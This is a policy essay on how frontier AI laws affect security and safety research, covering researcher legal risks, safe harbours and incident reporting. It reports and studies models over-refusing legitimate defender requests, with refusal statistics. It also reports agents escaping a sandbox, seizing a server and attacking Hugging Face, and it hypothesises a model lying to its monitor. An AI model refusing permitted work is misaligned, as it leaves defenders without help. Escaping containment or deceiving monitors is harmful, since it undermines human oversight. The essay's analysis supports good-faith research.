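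The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides changing how the bill treats state law, she would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Losing Obernolte's support would make it harder to find Republican votes in the Senate.

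The administration prefers voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord, and it has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. Colorado had replaced its law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled on it.

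Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to try again next year.

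Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expects a comprehensive federal law within a year. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) advises companies not to pause work on state compliance in the hope that Congress will override state laws. Meanwhile, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline for now, but the Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in January.

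## How the duties can deter security research

Frontier AI laws regulate developers, but they can also affect people who look for flaws in AI models or use models to look for flaws in other software. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that ten state bills impose duties on developers, not researchers, and that none has a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. Michigan's bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Its sponsors presumably had attacks on power grids in mind, but a developer worried about that clause might also refuse to help a hospital's security team interpret a scan of its own network, because an attacker would ask much the same questions.

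The hospital's team are defenders, who mainly need a model to answer their questions. Independent testers try to make released models misbehave, and depend on developers not closing their accounts. Academics who train models will rarely be subject to the duties, since few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but many of them build on weights that companies publish, and their work would suffer if companies stopped publishing them. A developer's own test team has much better access than any of these groups, but its employer may come to prefer that it finds nothing.

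### The legal risks researchers already face

A university researcher who wants to know whether a popular chatbot will help someone stalk a former partner has to ask it questions that the company's terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes what could happen to her if she does.

The company could close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason. This does the company almost no harm, but she may lose a tool she needs for the rest of her research. The company could also sue her for breaking its terms of service.

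A more serious risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so using an ordinary account for a forbidden purpose is now less likely to violate it. How the Act applies to attacks on AI models is still unclear.

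In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy should reassure someone who discovers that a chatbot leaks other customers' passwords, but it may not help a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives advice on stalking, because harmful advice isn't clearly a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

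Security researchers also face legal risk under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998, largely to protect films and music from piracy, but software is copyrighted too, so researchers eventually had to ask for an exemption.

Some developers have promised not to sue researchers who follow their rules. In 2024 these promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so such a promise protects a researcher much less if their findings embarrass the company.

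### How good is the evidence of deterrence?

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they describe one case in which an artist found that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images. The company banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees.

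They also report that some researchers choose less sensitive problems or share their findings only with close contacts, and that many prefer to test Meta's Llama models because they can run them on their own machines, where nobody can suspend their access. These effects are probably worse than a few lost accounts, because if researchers mostly test the models that are easiest to test, the public learns less about companies that don't welcome testing.

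The evidence is fairly weak, though, because it comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this research. The sample leaves out people whom the legal risks had deterred entirely, so it could understate the problem, but it can't show how many such people there are. The paper also cites dozens of published studies in which researchers got past models' safeguards, so plenty of research went ahead.

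In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office examined some of the same evidence in its review of exemptions from section 1201, which it holds every three years. Researchers had asked for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful outputs. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, mainly because section 1201 probably didn't apply. A researcher who writes a prompt that a model should have refused, or who opens a new account after a ban, is not breaking an access control in the statute's sense.

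The office also found no concrete example of research that section 1201 had deterred. One team had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated tests led to suspension, but did not mention legal risk. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished his project. The office concluded that companies' control of closed platforms was what inhibited research, and that a copyright exemption would not change that control. It also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that research outside it was illegal.

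The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, supported the exemption. It agreed that most of these techniques fell outside section 1201, but thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could violate that section. It also gave more weight to academics who said the law had discouraged them. The Copyright Office, which dismissed those statements as vague, was applying a demanding standard of proof to one statute, so its decision is not good evidence that researchers are undeterred in general. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the denial was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy".

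The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* takes a similar view. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can now cite the office's reasoning. But it does not protect someone who breaks encryption to study bias, and it does not affect liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### What has changed since 2024

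After seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue so that it covered academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside hackers who test their systems, published a framework for good-faith AI research. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that it also covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour, whom older promises usually left out. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't protect researchers testing a company that hasn't adopted it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that the OECD and the European Union have also promoted immunity for researchers who follow authorised disclosure procedures.

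The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review of copyright exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters of new exemptions must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. The office plans to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore last until October 2030. Anyone who wants an exemption for AI research will need the specific examples that were missing in 2024, but the people best placed to provide them may not want to describe in public the work they decided not to do.

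### Why a security duty leads to refusals

A duty to prevent misuse can make a developer too cautious, because the developer is held responsible for some of the harm that attackers do with its model but gains very little when a defender uses it to fix a flaw.

Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from an attacker. If the developer helps, it earns *v* from a defender but loses *L* in penalties and lawsuits if the customer turns out to be an attacker. Helping is worthwhile for the developer only if

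(1 − *p*)*v* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *v* / (*v* + *L*).

Suppose *v* is $1 and *L* is $1 million. The developer should refuse unless the chance of helping an attacker is below about one in a million. But if the defender's fix is worth $1,000 to everyone who uses the software, and an attack would do $1 million of damage, society gains from an answer whenever that chance is below about one in a thousand. The developer will refuse every request for which the chance falls between these two thresholds, although answering would do more good than harm.

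By the same formula, strict limits make sense when the potential damage is very large. If an attacker could use the answer to do $1 billion of damage, society's threshold also falls to about one in a million. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict the ability to break into well-protected systems, an ability OpenAI found in Astra, but much less reason to refuse to explain an old piece of malware.

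California's SB 53 creates only mild pressure of this kind, since a customer's misuse of a model does not by itself violate the law. Still, a company that has promised to block help with cyberattacks risks a penalty if it fails to follow its own procedures, but no penalty for turning away a defender. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have created stronger pressure, because after a successful attack a court would have examined the company's precautions.

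Models already refuse many defenders. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, studied 2,390 exchanges from a national competition in which American students protect live systems while professional hackers attack them. All the requests came from defenders. The models refused 12.2% of them outright, or about 290. The rate was much higher for some of the most useful tasks:

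| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the student had explained that the work was defensive. This suggests that models refused requests partly because of words that defenders dealing with malware can hardly avoid. But requests containing those words may also have asked for riskier things, and results from a competition may not apply to a company's daily work.

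An AI model's refusal is most harmful during an attack. In October, the Russian news site 72News relayed an Axios report about a break-in at OpenCode, an open-source platform. Its co-creator, Dax Raad, said hackers attacked continuously for two days. AI models helped his team investigate at first, then began to refuse when the team uploaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, calls the general problem a penalty on defenders, because attackers may be using models without these restrictions.

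None of this shows that a law caused the refusals. Developers have their own reasons not to help criminals, and they began restricting cyber requests before any state had penalised them. The evidence that refusals hurt defenders is stronger than the evidence that legal duties have increased refusals.

### Access for approved defenders

Developers have responded with programmes that give vetted users a less restricted model. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In its announcement, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Members still may not steal data, create malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

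In April OpenAI added higher tiers to its cyber defence programme for people willing to prove that they work in the field. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The model can help them look for flaws in compiled software without the source code, which matters to a hospital that runs programs it did not write.

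Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in July that security professionals still complained of inconsistent treatment after going through verification. The same request might get a full answer one day, a cautious summary the next and a refusal after that. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that a suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or exist only in a rare configuration, and that it is almost impossible to confirm the danger without trying to reproduce the flaw. A tester, like a criminal, therefore needs a working attack to find out whether a flaw can be exploited.

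Some teams have stopped asking AI developers for approval. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that deals in software flaws, said that his colleagues look for flaws on local systems, partly because an unpatched flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want to send it to anyone's cloud. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions are pushing law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open models such as GLM, which need nobody's approval. Stagno and Thompson both have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, and two accounts can't show how many teams have switched. But attackers can switch too, and the developer loses its chance to notice anyone who does.

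Limits are still worthwhile where closed models are far better than the alternatives. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests, so a criminal restricted to an older or weaker model would lose a lot of capability. Vetting also gives the developer somebody to contact if an approved account shows unusual activity.

OpenCode's experience supports both sides. Its engineers needed a less restricted model during an attack, but the hackers had stolen OpenCode's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. If OpenCode had already had special access through those keys, the hackers might have been able to use the less restricted model too. Approving defenders in advance would save time in an emergency, but it would also make their accounts more valuable to thieves.

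Vetting is much easier for some researchers than for others. A bank employee can show what she does for a living, while a student, a hobbyist or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder. Researchers who want to test the developer's own safeguards also have to ask permission from the company they may end up criticising. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers strongly felt that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its earlier access programmes. This does not prove favouritism, and those programmes had a backlog of applications. Still, if a legal duty leads a developer to put more abilities behind vetting, the developer also gains more control over who can check its work.

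### When it is cheaper not to test

A company that must disclose every alarming result of its own tests has a reason not to look.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. A thorough test costs $200,000 and would certainly detect the ability if it exists. A quick test costs $50,000 and would have only a 25% chance of detecting it, so the overall chance of an alarming result is 5%. Finding the danger early saves the company $5 million because it won't have to withdraw the model later. Disclosing the danger costs it $10 million in delays, lost sales and legal work.

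Without a duty to disclose, the thorough test is worth an expected 0.2 × $5 million − $200,000 = $800,000 to the company. A duty to disclose reduces this by 0.2 × $10 million, to an expected loss of $1.2 million. The table shows the result for each choice, and what happens if the law also requires testing, assuming that a company breaking the testing rule can expect to pay $2 million.

| Legal rule | No test | Quick test | Thorough test | Cheapest choice |
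|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose or test | $0 | +$0.2 million | +$0.8 million | Thorough test |
| Duty to disclose alarming results | $0 | −$0.3 million | −$1.2 million | No test |
| Duty to disclose, and to run some test | −$2 million | −$0.3 million | −$1.2 million | Quick test |
| Duty to disclose, and to run the thorough test | −$2 million | −$2.3 million | −$1.2 million | Thorough test |

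The disclosure duty on its own makes things worse here, because the company stops running a test it would have run voluntarily. If the law simply requires "a test", the company runs only the quick one, which misses three in four dangers. It runs the thorough test again only when the law sets a minimum standard for testing.

Even this depends on the penalty. The thorough test costs the company a net $1.2 million, so skipping testing and paying California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would still be cheaper, even if the state were certain to find out. A legislature could instead forbid release until the test is complete, which would probably matter more to a developer than the fine.

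Reducing the cost of disclosure would also help. In this example, if disclosure cost the company less than $4 million, the thorough test would be worth running even without a rule requiring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessments of AI companies, describes existing regimes that reduce penalties for organisations that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. However, lower penalties would not remove the cost of a delayed release, which may be most of the $10 million.

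Companies do run tests that might embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its concerns about Astra's hacking ability well before SB 53 required it to. A developer may want to know about a danger to protect its own systems, or because its business customers will ask. It would also look terrible if it came out after a catastrophe that the developer had deliberately avoided testing. So the more realistic worry is that a developer will run only the required tests and avoid more searching ones. SB 53 leaves plenty of room for this because it prescribes no particular tests.

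Incident reporting creates the same incentive. If companies had to report every sandbox escape to the state, a test team might choose easier exercises in which a model is unlikely to escape. SB 53's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception only partly avoids this. A minimum standard would therefore have to cover how closely a company monitors its tests as well as which tests it runs.

### Sending unpatched flaws to governments

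Rules on vulnerability reporting create a different problem for security researchers. When researchers find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, they usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once there is a fix. Some governments now want to be told about vulnerabilities before a fix exists.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software or connected devices to report any flaw in their products that they learn somebody is actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

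More than 50 security experts objected to the plan in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that government agencies would use the flaws for spying, and that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. They also thought early reporting would interfere with cooperation between researchers and manufacturers. A researcher who trusts a company to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed may hesitate to report the flaw if the company has to pass it on the next day.

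The final law addresses some of these objections. It covers only flaws that a malicious actor has already exploited, so at least one attacker already knows about them. According to its explanatory text, manufacturers need not report flaws discovered through good-faith testing. The national team can also delay passing a report to other countries if spreading it would be dangerous. These provisions address the worry about researchers well, provided that companies read the explanatory text. They address spying less well, because officials still receive reports of unpatched flaws. The system is three months old, so it is too early to know whether researchers have changed their behaviour.

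AI agents make it harder to decide who counts as a "malicious actor". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had told them to. If such an agent exploited a flaw in a product, the manufacturer would have to decide whether to treat a badly contained test as an attack. Reporting it would be safer, since the victim suffers the same damage either way.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, go much further. Companies must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before there is a fix, or give details of an unpublished one to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The government presents the rules as a way to get flaws fixed in an orderly way and to keep early publication from helping criminals,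 which is a real risk.

Chinese researchers have reason to be careful about whom they tell first when they find a flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the software's volunteer maintainers, as good practice recommends. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

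A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports sent to the ministry can reach organisations connected to China's intelligence service. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rules probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders can't link particular reports to particular attacks, but critics of the European law fear that reported flaws will be exploited in this way.

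The United States has chosen a voluntary system for reporting software flaws that AI models discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House set up to check reports, remove duplicates and get fixes to software makers faster. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together. Researchers might reasonably worry about how the military would use unpatched flaws, but those who distrust the arrangement can still report flaws directly to the software's maker.

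## Drafting duties that protect good-faith research

SB 53's two exclusions for testing both depend on the test's purpose, which the developer chooses and describes. Under the first, giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. The second covers deception by a model in a test designed to elicit it.

### Exclusions for testing

The deployment exclusion lets outsiders examine a model before the developer has written its transparency report, when their findings can still easily change the product. A company could abuse it by giving a new model to 20,000 paying customers and calling this an "evaluation preview". The words "primary purpose" would let the Attorney General argue that this was a launch, but he would have to prove what the company mainly wanted. A clearer exclusion would apply only if the recipients agreed in writing to test the model,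 did not pay for it and kept it out of their ordinary business. It should also mention research, as Illinois does, so that a scientist studying a model's internal workings would not have to argue that she is evaluating it.

The deception exclusion fails when the effects of a test leave the test environment. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will lie to its monitor, and the model lies, then gets onto the internet and deletes another company's files. The exclusion applies because the developer designed the test to elicit deception. No other part of the definition covers the attack, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. A developer could also add a deception exercise to most of its tests and argue that the exclusion applies to them all.

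*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* offers a better starting point, because it defines an incident by its effects. An exclusion for tests could do the same:

> A developer does not have to report what a model does in a test as long as every effect stays inside the test environment. That environment consists of the computers, networks, accounts and data that the developer listed in writing before the test, uses for no other work, and owns or has the owner's permission to use. The exclusion ends if the model gains access to, changes or sends data to anything outside the environment, or disables monitoring that is not a target of the test.

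This exclusion is useful only in a law that also requires reports of near misses, such as those on the short list proposed above. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have used the exclusion to avoid reporting its agents' escape to the internet, their takeover of an internal server or the attack on Hugging Face, whichever skill it was testing.

A developer might try to list its whole corporate network, or even the internet, as the test environment. The conditions about other work and the owner's permission prevent this. But some tests, including some of the UK AI Security Institute's, deliberately allow internet access, and they would lose the exclusion if the agent opened a news site. The clause therefore needs an exception for reading public web pages, and developers should have to keep the browsing logs, because an agent can hide data in the address of a page it requests.

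Britain may soon face the same drafting problem. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government is looking at how to identify and report near misses, and that two of its agencies are considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

### New York's exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium for the state's research institutions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. The National Law Review describes the RAISE Act exemption as covering New York universities, so a university in another state should check the wording before relying on it.

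The exemption spares universities paperwork designed for large companies. It makes little difference today, but if the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $12.5 million in six years.

A company could abuse the exemption by paying a university laboratory to train a model and then taking the weights. The exemption should therefore end when the university transfers a model to a company or offers it to the public. Exempt universities should still have to report incidents, since a model stolen from a university is as dangerous as the same model stolen from a company.

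Most academics who find flaws in AI models have never trained a frontier model. They test models that others developed, so an exemption from developers' duties does not help them.

### Who counts as a good-faith researcher

A research safe harbour has to protect a graduate student who tricks a chatbot into revealing dangerous instructions, but not a thief who says he was doing the same. A statute could protect anyone who:

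1. tests an AI system mainly to find, understand or help fix a security or safety flaw;
2. takes reasonable care to avoid harm, and stops any automated tool that goes beyond the planned test;
3. copies only the data needed to prove the flaw, and deletes it once the developer has fixed the flaw;
4. tells the developer within seven days of confirming the flaw, and allows up to 90 days for a fix before publishing details;
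5. does not threaten to publish, sell or use the flaw in order to get money.

The usual model for the purpose test is the 2022 federal charging policy, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. It protects people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith work on a security flaw and use what they learn "primarily" to make such systems safer. "Solely" is too strict, because a consultant may also hope to win clients. Adding "or safety" would extend the protection to research on harmful answers, but it would also let anyone curious about bombs claim to be a safety researcher. Distinguishing researchers from criminals must therefore depend mostly on the other four conditions.

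A company can easily broaden the condition that researchers avoid harm. IBM (2025) adopts most of the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research but adds IBM to the parties researchers must avoid harming. IBM might then argue that an accurate but embarrassing paper had harmed it. A statute should count as harm only damage from the testing itself, such as a crashed server.

Anthropic's disclosure policy sensibly limits researchers to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists, and bars them from copying data out of the system or deleting it. Someone who finds that changing a number in a web address opens another customer's conversation can open one conversation, record that it worked and stop, because opening 10,000 more would prove nothing further. A complete ban on seeing personal data would go too far, since even that one conversation may contain some.

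The same policy asks researchers not to reveal a flaw without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. The 90-day deadline keeps a slow company from delaying publication indefinitely. Some ways of getting past a model's safeguards will take longer than that to fix. In those cases, the researcher should be free to describe the weakness while leaving out the prompts that exploit it.

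The Justice Department's policy excludes anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner, even if they call it research. A rule against threats excludes the same people without forbidding payment. Many companies advertise rewards for finding flaws, and a researcher who asks for one is not extorting anybody.

Somebody also has to decide whether a researcher met the conditions. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies that use its platform, recommends that protection apply by default and not be withdrawn retroactively, and that the organisation under test not decide alone what counts as good faith. These are good principles for a statute too, with a court as the final judge.

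### The laws and contracts a safe harbour has to cover

A researcher gains little from protection under one law if the company can use another against them. Under Justice Department policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, but companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

A complete safe harbour would cover criminal charges and private lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, state computer-crime laws and section 1201 of the copyright statute, as well as claims that the researcher broke the terms of service. It should also limit account closures, which a promise not to sue does not prevent.

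A ban on all suspensions would be unworkable, because an automated system that detects 300 attempts to get past a filter cannot distinguish a researcher from a criminal. The law could let the developer suspend the account but require it to restore access within five working days of receiving evidence that the work qualified as good-faith research. If the developer still refused, the researcher could appeal.

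Some companies promise part of this voluntarily. Those that adopt the AI safe harbour announced by HackerOne (2026) agree not to take legal action against researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if somebody else sues over authorised research. The safe harbour applies only to systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests an AI assistant may still face legal action if the assistant reads emails on another company's servers.

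The software platform GitHub handles this risk well in its bug bounty terms. It does not give a researcher's name to a third party without the researcher's written permission. Before sharing even the substance of a report, it tells the researcher and gets the third party to promise not to take legal action against them. A statute could require the same of every large developer.

HackerOne notes that clear authorisation may also help companies distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that privacy law would require them to report. Yet in February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

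California cannot change federal law, so a state safe harbour would leave the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in force. But the state could require large developers to publish an authorisation for research that meets the five conditions. This advance authorisation would make it much harder for prosecutors and companies to treat the access as hacking.

### Portugal, Britain and the voluntary model

Portugal protects good-faith security research in criminal law, through a decree in force since 3 April 2026 (ECIJA, *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal*, 2026). Unauthorised access and interception of data may go unpunished if a person does them solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security (ThaiCERT, *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems*, 2025). Among other conditions, researchers must not act for economic advantage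 or violate protected personal data (Infosecurity Magazine, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*). Read strictly, the first condition could exclude people who look for flaws to earn rewards, and the second could exclude a researcher who opened one stranger's conversation.

A statute can also be so narrow that it protects almost nobody. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers, and the King's Speech in May 2026 announced that a National Security Bill would reform the Computer Misuse Act. People briefed on the plans told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop on identifying a flaw, before confirming that it was real. System owners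 routinely ask for proof that a flaw is real before they act.

Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce. They would also have to do the tests personally, so it is unclear whether they could use an AI agent.

The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. That concern is reasonable, but the British industry says that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. The Home Office said it would keep refining the proposal. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, published on 3 December, covers other plans for the same bill but not the defence for researchers.

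| Model | What it prevents | Does it cover AI safety research that is not about security? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Federal hacking charges | Not clearly | Companies can still sue |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Legal action by companies that adopt it | Yes | Voluntary, and limited to the company's own systems |
| Portugal's decree | Punishment for unauthorised access and interception | Not clearly | Strict conditions on economic advantage and personal data |
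| UK plans, as described in May 2026 | Conviction for scanning | No | About 300 people would qualify |

HackerOne says its AI safe harbour follows recommendations in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others. Besides legal protection, the paper calls for standard flaw reports with agreed rules for researchers, developer-run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, and shared infrastructure to send a report to everyone it affects. These additions are useful because researchers who are protected from lawsuits may still have their reports ignored.

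### Protecting companies that report their own failures

A developer that reports an incident may be giving the state evidence against itself. SB 53 keeps the report out of public records but does not limit its use in a penalty case.

Suppose an agent escapes because a company violated its own safety framework. The company could owe $1 million for the violation and another $1 million if it fails to report the escape. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering the matter on its own, silence has an expected cost of 10% × $2 million = $200,000, while reporting costs $1 million. The legislature could make reporting cheaper than silence by raising the penalty for not reporting above $9 million, or by cutting the penalty for a violation that the company reports by more than 80%.

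*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a narrower protection, against liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. It also suggests that companies in a voluntary system post a kind of bond, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. If the company in the example still had $10 million on deposit and would lose it for concealment, the expected cost of silence would rise to $1.2 million, and reporting would be cheaper even without immunity. But a company that expected to have something to hide might not join.

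Full immunity from the civil penalty seems the best option for a mandatory system, since California's fines are too small to deter large companies much anyway. A state gives up little deterrence and may get a prompt, candid account. It should attach these conditions:

- The developer reports by the deadline, before an investigation has begun.
- The report is complete and honest, and the developer preserves its logs.
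- The developer repairs the cause and lets somebody check the repair.
- The violation was not deliberate, and the developer has not already had immunity for a failure with the same cause.

The last condition denies immunity to a company that skips a promised test to release a model a week early and then reports itself the next day. Aviation's immunity for pilots also excludes deliberate violations. False reports and destroyed logs have to stay punishable, or companies would gain immunity without giving the state anything useful.

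The protection should not cover the company's underlying records. Otherwise, a company could shield every damaging document by attaching it to its report. Victims should also remain free to sue, because the state has no good reason to waive another company's claim for stolen data. Immunity from a fine should not prevent a court from ordering a developer to stop something dangerous.

Nobody knows how much more companies would disclose under such a rule, so GovAI's recommendation to pilot safe harbours is a good one. A state could grant the immunity for three years and then check whether companies were reporting earlier and in more detail.

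### What developers should owe researchers and defenders

California requires every frontier developer's transparency report to include a way to contact the company. A developer could comply with a web form that nobody reads, so a better rule would require it to acknowledge a flaw report within two working days and to say within 14 whether it accepts the finding.

A duty to review outside reports could overwhelm developers, because people can use AI to write thousands of plausible but worthless ones. A company that received 5,000 reports a month and spent half an hour on each would need about 16 full-time reviewers. The law could let developers use software to reject reports whose findings it cannot reproduce, as long as the sender can ask once for a person to look.

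A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on another's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear exactly how they use the agreement. A legal duty to pass on a flaw that probably affects other developers would make this sharing depend less on goodwill. The researcher who found the flaw should be told when it is passed on.

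Requests for access need deadlines even more than flaw reports do. According to Johnson, OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and assigns work at its discretion, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Although this is a reasonable way to hire testers, it is a poor way to decide who may check the company's claims. A statute could require large developers to decide on a researcher's application within 15 working days, explain any refusal, and allow an appeal to someone outside the company, such as one of California's independent verification organisations. Developers should judge applicants on their plans, precautions and past conduct. Applicants should not need an employer's name or a personal contact, and the developer should have no power to veto their results.

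Defenders under attack need an answer within hours. The developer could grant them temporary access with close monitoring and review the decision afterwards.

Some criminals will apply for research access, and some of them will be approved. The law should excuse a developer that followed a sound vetting procedure and acted promptly on signs of misuse. Without that protection, developers would have a strong incentive to refuse difficult cases.

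The last duty is to keep dangerous details confidential for a time. An incident report to the state should describe a flaw's severity and the products it affects, but leave out working attack instructions until there is a fix, unless officials need them to protect people. California requires its officials to "strongly consider" cybersecurity risks before they pass a report on. In New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office may consider them at its discretion. California's wording is better, but neither state's wording forbids officials from using the flaws for spying, which a statute could do in one sentence.

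Developers could abuse this duty by calling any embarrassing fact an unpatched flaw. A 90-day limit, renewable only if an outside expert agrees that publication is still dangerous, would make that harder.

### Four cases

A psychologist at a public university discovers that a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent if she alternates between two languages. She has used three accounts and about 400 prompts. At present she is unlikely to face federal charges, but the company can close her accounts and might sue her for breaching its terms of service. New York's university exemption doesn't help her because she hasn't trained a model. Under the clauses above, she would keep only enough of the dangerous text to prove the flaw, and would report the flaw within seven days. The company would have to restore her accounts and tell other developers whose models the flaw probably affects.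 After 90 days she could publish her finding without the prompts. The clauses protect her well, although she might wait a few days for her accounts.

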